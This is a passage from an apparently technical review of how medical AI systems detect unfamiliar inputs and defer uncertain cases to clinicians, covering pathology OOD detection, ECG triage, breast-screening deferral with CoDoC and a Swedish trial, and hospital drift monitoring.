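TRUECAM requires training a network and calibrating on about 100 patients. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (August 2026), Kahya, Chen and colleagues present ZIO, a detector that needs only one example slide and a written description for each familiar cancer. It uses existing vision-language models, TITAN for whole slides or CONCH for tiles, without training them further.

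For each cancer, the method averages the embeddings of sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma" to get a text prototype. The embedding of the example slide is the image prototype. ZIO combines the two with equal weight and rescales the result to a length of 1:

w = (½ w(image) + ½ w(text)) / ‖½ w(image) + ½ w(text)‖

It then calculates the cosine similarity between a new slide and each combined prototype, and flags the slide if the highest similarity is below a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar slides.

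Combining the image and text prototypes makes it harder for a slide to pass by matching only the example's peculiarities, such as its stain. Suppose the image prototype is (1, 0) and the text prototype is (0, 1), so the combined prototype is (0.71, 0.71). A slide at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to the image prototype but only 0.71 to the combined one. A slide at (0.8, 0.6), which partly matches both, has a similarity of 0.99 to the combined one.

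To limit the effect of tissue that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the tile version builds the image prototype from the ten tiles that best match the text, and scores a new slide by its ten best matches for each cancer. TRUECAM removes tiles for a similar purpose, but ZIO selects them by their match to text instead of by clustering.

| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC, whole slide | AUROC, tiles | Accepted, whole slide | Accepted, tiles |
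|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer (CPTAC) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Womb cancer (CPTAC) | 0.937 | 0.950 | 37.7% | 24.0% |
| Breast cancer (CPTAC) | 0.951 | 0.866 | 25.1% | 53.5% |
| Breast cancer (TCGA) | 0.955 | 0.901 | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Colon cancer (CPTAC) | 0.987 | 0.812 | 6.4% | 80.0% |

*ZIO with the two common lung cancers from CPTAC as familiar data. "Accepted" is FPR95 with familiar slides as the positive class. From Kahya and colleagues.*

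The whole-slide version is the safer choice, since the tile version accepted four out of five colon cancers from CPTAC. The whole-slide AUROC was almost the same for two sets of breast cancer slides, even though only one set came from the same programme as the familiar lung slides. This suggests that the detector was responding mainly to the tissue rather than to the source of the slides.

Ju and colleagues found that using the highest similarity directly worked poorly on unseen diseases in two of the three models they tested. The better results here may come from the example slide. With text alone, the whole-slide AUROC for breast cancer from CPTAC was 0.911, and the share accepted was 36.9%.

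ZIO had a higher average AUROC than all 40 detectors that Kahya and colleagues compared it with, but the comparison may not have been entirely fair to the other detectors. The team ran them on a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, trained on slide embeddings reshaped into an image one pixel high. The Mahalanobis distance still reached 0.936 on breast cancer slides from TCGA, close to ZIO's 0.955. Applying the Mahalanobis distance directly to TITAN's embeddings would have been a stronger test.

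Other lung diseases are the most relevant cases for a lung cancer classifier. With TCGA slides as the familiar data, ZIO reached an AUROC of 0.976 on lung tissue with non-cancerous findings and 0.973 on benign conditions that resemble cancer. Its AUROC fell to 0.870 on rare lung cancers, including small-cell carcinoma, compared with 0.797 for the Mahalanobis distance. TRUECAM's high scores on normal tissue may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle a rare cancer.

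Even the 0.870 may be optimistic, because the rare cancers came from a different collection than the familiar slides. That collection also contains 623 slides of the two common lung cancers, so the team could have compared rare and common cancers within it.

ZIO needs little data, which is most useful for diseases with too few cases to train an ordinary detector. Kahya and colleagues treated seven rare brain tumours as familiar and 118 other brain cancers as unfamiliar. With one example slide per familiar tumour, the whole-slide version reached an AUROC of 0.926, and ten examples raised it only to 0.938. The threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar tumours also accepted 28% of the unfamiliar ones.

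## Handing cases to clinicians in ECG triage and breast screening

Deferring a case makes sense only if the clinician's answer improves on the model's enough to justify the time it takes. The cancer systems deferred slides whenever conformal prediction left more than one possible diagnosis, without considering how long a pathologist's reading takes or how often it is wrong. A cost-based deferral rule accounts for both.

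### Comparing two expected costs

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs L and a clinician's review costs c, in the same unit. For a given case, the model is wrong with probability e(m) and the clinician with probability e(c). The expected costs are:

model answers: L × e(m)

clinician answers: L × e(c) + c

Deferral is cheaper when the first cost is higher than the second. Dividing both by L gives the rule:

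defer if e(m) > e(c) + c/L

If the loss from an error (L) is 50 times the loss from a clinician's review (c), c/L is 2%. If clinicians err in 3% of cases, the model should defer whenever its own error probability is above 5%, the sum of the two percentages.

| Model's error probability | Cost if the model answers | Cost if the clinician answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
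| 10% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

*Expected cost per case, in units of one review.*

However heavily errors are weighted, the threshold never falls below the clinician's error rate of 3%, because below that the clinician would make more mistakes than the model. If an error counts as much as 500 reviews instead of 50, for example, the threshold falls from 5% to 3.2%.

In practice, a missed heart attack does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose we would accept up to 500 clinician reviews to prevent one missed heart attack, and up to 10 to prevent one false alarm. If clinicians made no errors, the model should defer a "no" when the probability of a heart attack is above 0.2%, and a "yes" when the probability of no heart attack is above 10%. A single confidence threshold for both answers would defer too few "no" answers or too many "yes" answers.

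The clinician's error rate also varies between cases. If noise from a loose electrode obscures the heartbeat, the model might err 31% of the time and a cardiologist 30%, so a review would achieve almost nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, so in theory a second reading of the same ECG cannot reduce it, and the patient needs a new recording or a different test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and a clinician can help with these cases. Unfamiliar inputs mainly cause epistemic uncertainty.

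This suggests sending the two kinds of case to different places, but de Jong and colleagues consider that infeasible for now. Current methods cannot reliably separate the two sources in classification, and their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

### When the error estimate is wrong

The rule requires the model's error probability for each new patient, which developers can estimate only from past patients. For example, they may find that the model was wrong on 2% of past ECGs with a certain confidence score. Dataset shift can make this estimate useless. If a new device raises the true error rate to 20% while the scores stay the same, the model still answers under the rule. On 1,000 such recordings, the model would make 200 errors and clinicians about 30.

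An OOD flag adds a warning that the past error rate may not apply. Suppose the model errs in 20% of unfamiliar cases and 2% of familiar ones, and a share q of the flagged cases are truly unfamiliar. The model's error rate among flagged cases is then:

q × 20% + (1 − q) × 2%

This exceeds the 5% threshold if more than one flag in six is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 recordings, 10 of the 59 flags were correct, so the benefit of reviewing them would about match the burden. Elul and colleagues' indicator lost 60% of familiar segments, and in the clinic example only 15% of its flags were correct, so the burden would slightly outweigh the benefit.

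An OOD detector can be worth using even if most of its flags are false, provided the model does badly enough on unfamiliar inputs. If the model errs in only 4% of flagged cases, handing them to clinicians is a waste even when the flags are correct. AUROC for OOD detection cannot distinguish these situations because it does not include the model's errors. A hospital would have to get diagnoses for a sample of flagged cases to tell which applies.

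### Referring uncertain ECGs in a simulation

In *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Vranken and colleagues simulated a network that refers its uncertain cases to a physician. They compared six ways of estimating uncertainty on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets. The two best methods both modelled noise in the data and uncertainty in the network itself. One used variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of a single value. The other combined several networks, each with an extra output.

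The researchers then varied the uncertainty threshold until the network's performance was clinically acceptable. Its accuracy rose as it referred more of the uncertain ECGs. In *The 12-lead surface electrocardiogram*, an editorial in the same journal issue, de Jaegere, Lumens and Bruining (2021) point out that this also worked on a dataset the network had not seen. This is encouraging because an uncertainty estimate is most useful if it still works on unfamiliar recordings.

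A threshold chosen on familiar ECGs may not give the same accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Rejecting uncertain cases can improve accuracy on both datasets and still leave many more errors on the unfamiliar one. One editorial reports that an ordinary network's confidence was off by roughly 30%, and that it tended to be too high on small datasets and too low on large ones. A hospital that used these confidence scores to decide which cases to hand to clinicians would defer the wrong number of patients.

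*Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification* (Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on ECGs that can have several diagnoses at once. Ensembles of networks gave the most robust estimates, but as in earlier work, the methods had trouble quantifying uncertainty accurately under dataset shift. The study also found that retraining the network on the ECGs it was least certain about improved it more than retraining on a random selection, so a clinician's answer on a deferred case can also help future patients.

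### Triage in Utrecht without a class for doubtful ECGs

At the University Medical Center Utrecht, a cardiologist or cardiology resident reads every ECG from other departments within 24 hours. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* (van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network called DELTAnet could reduce this work. The researchers had trained it on 336,835 ECGs to sort recordings into four classes by how soon a cardiologist should be involved.

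| Predicted class | Proposed action | Patients | Cardiologist consulted | Management changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No reading by a cardiologist | 529 | 15% | 6% |
| Abnormal, not acute | Low-priority consultation | 373 | 31% | 19% |
| Subacute | Moderate-priority consultation | 29 | 66% | 59% |
| Acute | Immediate consultation | 82 | 66% | 57% |

*The last two columns show what happened in ordinary care, without DELTAnet. From van de Leur and colleagues.*

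DELTAnet routes ECGs by urgency and has no class for doubtful ones. If it labels an unfamiliar recording "normal", no cardiologist reads it. The study left out 48 of the 1,061 eligible patients because the physician who read their ECGs had marked the quality as insufficient. In the proposed workflow, DELTAnet would receive such recordings before anyone had looked at them, so the hospital would need a way to catch them. The noise filters that Ibrahim and colleagues tested would be a natural choice.

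The team ran DELTAnet on ECGs from October 2019 and compared its output with the final clinical diagnosis, which took account of blood tests and scans of the coronary arteries. The published rates imply that it recognised 22 of 23 acute cases and raised 60 false acute alarms. By the deferral rule, fewer than four consultations per acute case is well worthwhile if missing one is even as bad as 50 reviews. But with only 23 acute cases, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 78%. The missed patient had chest pain and an unusual ECG, and turned out to have unstable angina, a condition that can lead to a heart attack.

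If cardiologists had skipped the "normal" ECGs, they would have had 52% fewer to read. Of the 529 patients with these ECGs, 57 had an abnormality that was not acute, most often a non-specific change in the ST segment. Doctors had consulted a cardiologist about 79 patients and changed the management of 34, one of whom had an acute coronary syndrome without clear signs on the ECG. Van de Leur and colleagues argue that the hospital would not have overlooked any of these 34, because the patient's symptoms or history, rather than the ECG, had prompted the consultation.

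That is plausible, but it assumes that a doctor who sees "normal" on the screen would still call the cardiologist. The study could not test this because the doctors never saw the predictions. Its conclusion that DELTAnet is safe for clinical use therefore goes beyond its evidence. The team acknowledges that the effect on doctors' decisions is unknown and recommends a randomised trial. It also lists uncertainty estimates as future work, although the Utrecht simulation had tested them two years earlier.

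### An "uncertain" class for heart attacks

In 2025, a team from the University of Rochester, the University of North Carolina and Emory University sorted ECGs into high risk, low risk and uncertain, using a network trained on PTB-XL to recognise heart attacks. They set the cut-offs with conformal prediction, which uses earlier cases with known diagnoses, and chose them to keep the error rate below 10%.

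| Method | ECGs given an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No conformal prediction | 100% | 0.923 |
| One calibration for all ECGs | 84.8% | 0.932 |
| Separate calibration for each class | 86.7% | 0.943 |
| Learn-then-test | 77.3% | 0.861 |

Calibrating separately for patients with and without a heart attack gave the best AUROC and the fewest deferrals. Learn-then-test, which chooses cut-offs through a series of statistical tests, deferred the most ECGs and had a lower AUROC than the network without any deferral. Deferring the hardest cases should improve performance on the rest, so learn-then-test seems a poor fit here.

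AUROC is awkward for comparing these methods because each one classifies a different set of ECGs. A hospital would learn more from the number of heart attacks in the low-risk group, because nobody would look for them there. A 10% error limit is also lenient for a disease in which a delay of minutes can harm the patient.

The uncertain ECGs were meant to go for further evaluation, but no clinician evaluated them in this experiment. The researchers want to explore using the method on ECGs recorded before patients reach hospital, which would require recalibrating it on such recordings.

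### Learning where the radiologist does better

Breast screening studies are much larger. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, but in the US a single radiologist usually reads it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) present CoDoC, a system that decides which mammograms need a human reader, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

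CoDoC's only input is the score that an existing AI system gives a mammogram, so it works with commercial products that a hospital cannot modify. It learns from past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. From these, it estimates at which scores the clinicians did better than the AI.

Let θ be the score above which the AI would recall a woman for further tests. If her score z is below θ, the AI would clear her. Deferring her case helps if she has cancer and the clinicians recall her, and does harm if she is healthy and they recall her. The advantage of deferring at that score can be written as:

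A(z) = λ × p(z, recalled | cancer) − (1 − λ) × p(z, recalled | no cancer)

If z is above θ, the AI would recall her, so deferral makes a difference only if the clinicians clear her:

A(z) = (1 − λ) × p(z, cleared | no cancer) − λ × p(z, cleared | cancer)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and a band of scores just below θ contains 4% of the women with cancer and 5% of those without. If clinicians would recall half of the women with cancer in this band and a tenth of those without, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.75%, so CoDoC defers to them. In a band of very low scores, clinicians might recall only 0.1% of all women with cancer and 1% of all women without. The advantage is then −0.45%, so the AI clears these women without deferring.

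This is the cost rule with λ in place of the costs of the two errors. The formula has no term for the radiologist's time. CoDoC still reduces workload, because the AI does at least as well as the clinicians for most scores.

Cancer is rare in screening, so the estimate at each score is based on very few cancers. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. With plenty of past cases, smoothing gave almost the same results as searching for the best pair of thresholds, but it helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

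### Fewer recalls with a third of the readings

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
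| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

*From Dvijotham and colleagues, for the settings that favour specificity.*

CoDoC with deferral to double reading found about as many cancers as double reading alone, while reducing recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and the number of human readings by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

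The researchers also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, for 15% of one reader's workload. The last row of the table supports this less clearly, because specificity was slightly higher than with double reading but sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 of the 414 cancers. When testing whether CoDoC was no worse than its competitors, the researchers accepted a loss of up to 5 points, which would be about 21 cancers in this group.

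A second test, in New York, used an AI from a different developer. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so this sensitivity means that CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

The test most relevant to unfamiliar data took place at an American community screening centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. The AI did noticeably worse there than in England. The team relearned the deferral rule from 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and left the AI unchanged. Depending on the setting, CoDoC then had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the centre's single readers, or a sensitivity 6.9 points higher, with 55% fewer readings. Relearning the rule is therefore a good response to a known dataset shift. But it requires cases with known outcomes,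 which take months or years to collect, and the old rule would stay in use until then.

A score can also reveal some weaknesses that nobody specified in advance. In England, the AI had much lower specificity than the first reader for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases to clinicians without using age as an input. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though CoDoC did not outperform the first reader in this group.

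In other settings, no score-based rule helps. The team also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, with five commercial AI systems. It improved specificity for three of them but not for the two best. There was almost nothing to gain for these two even when the researchers favoured the rule by letting it defer up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitting these directly to the test data, because the radiologists did not outperform either system by enough at any score.

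### A randomised trial in Sweden

CoDoC's results come from simulations using old readings. The strongest evidence on AI-based routing comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram's risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

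Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

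The interval cancers matter because sensitivity can rise even when their number doesn't fall. Suppose double reading finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear before the next screening. Sensitivity is then 74%. If AI-supported screening finds 100 and the same 26 appear, sensitivity is 79%. Some of the additional cancers may have been caught early enough to save a life, while others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's workload result is therefore better supported than any claim that the AI stops dangerous cancers from being missed.

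The Swedish system is also more cautious than CoDoC, because at least one radiologist examines every mammogram. In the version of CoDoC that defers to double reading, the AI alone assesses roughly two-thirds of women.

Both systems route mammograms by the AI's score, without checking whether the image is unfamiliar to the model. This works as long as the score means the same thing for every mammogram. A breast implant or a new X-ray machine could produce a low score for reasons unrelated to cancer. CoDoC might then clear the woman without anyone looking at her images, and the Swedish system would probably give her one radiologist instead of two. A hospital could add an OOD detector that sends flagged mammograms to double reading regardless of their score, but neither study tested this.

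### How clinicians respond to a deferred case

The cost rule treats the clinician's error rate as fixed, but deferral may change it. A radiologist who receives only the cases the AI defers has a harder and more unusual list than before. Knowing that the AI deferred a case could also make the radiologist more careful, or more inclined to recall the woman to be safe. CoDoC's simulations miss these effects because the original readers did not know that an AI would later defer some of their cases. If errors on deferred cases rose from 3% to 6%, the threshold in the example would rise from 5% to 8%, and the model should defer fewer cases.

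Clinicians sometimes rely too much or too little on AI systems that offer a second opinion on a diagnosis. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call these failures misuse and disuse in *Calibrating Reliance*. Flags could cause similar problems. Staff may start to ignore them after seeing many false ones, or may check unflagged cases less carefully, as with automatic organ outlines.

van de Leur and colleagues consider alarm fatigue a limited risk in Utrecht because false acute alarms made up only 5.9% of all ECGs. But a cardiologist on call would experience them differently. Of the 82 ECGs labelled acute, 73% were false alarms, and those are the ones that would interrupt the cardiologist's work.

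De Jong and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find a conformal set easier to use than an uncertainty score, because it lists the diagnoses to consider. They reviewed work published before 2024 and concluded that promising methods exist but that research is needed on how people interact with them in a clinic. The ECG studies and CoDoC have not filled this gap, since none of them showed a flag to a clinician treating a patient. The Swedish radiologists used an AI in routine screening, but it gave them risk scores and highlighted areas, and it did not abstain.

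A trial could measure the effect directly by showing the flag to a random half of the clinicians reading the same cases, then comparing the two groups' errors and reading times. This would measure clinicians' error rate on deferred cases, the input to the rule that stored data cannot provide.

### Detecting a change in the whole patient stream

A batch test like the one Olsson and colleagues used on prostate biopsies can also monitor a hospital's whole stream of patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, did this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their statistical test compared batches of X-rays using both a compressed version of each image and the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings. The test detected the first wave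 of COVID-19, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed. Its sensitivity depended heavily on batch size. When the team artificially increased the proportion of men by 40%, the test missed the change with 500 X-rays per batch but detected it with 4,000, which a small hospital could need months to collect.

Such an alarm can occur even when the classifier is as accurate as before. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by shifting the embeddings of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that have no effect on the final layers' outputs. A monitor that tracked the embeddings raised an alarm in all six tests, and one that tracked the outputs raised none. When the team altered the images themselves, such as by blurring or darkening them, the embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output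 monitor in 52%. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to have clinicians label a sample of recent cases and remeasure the model's error rate. If the rate has risen, the hospital can defer more cases to clinicians until someone retrains or recalibrates the model.
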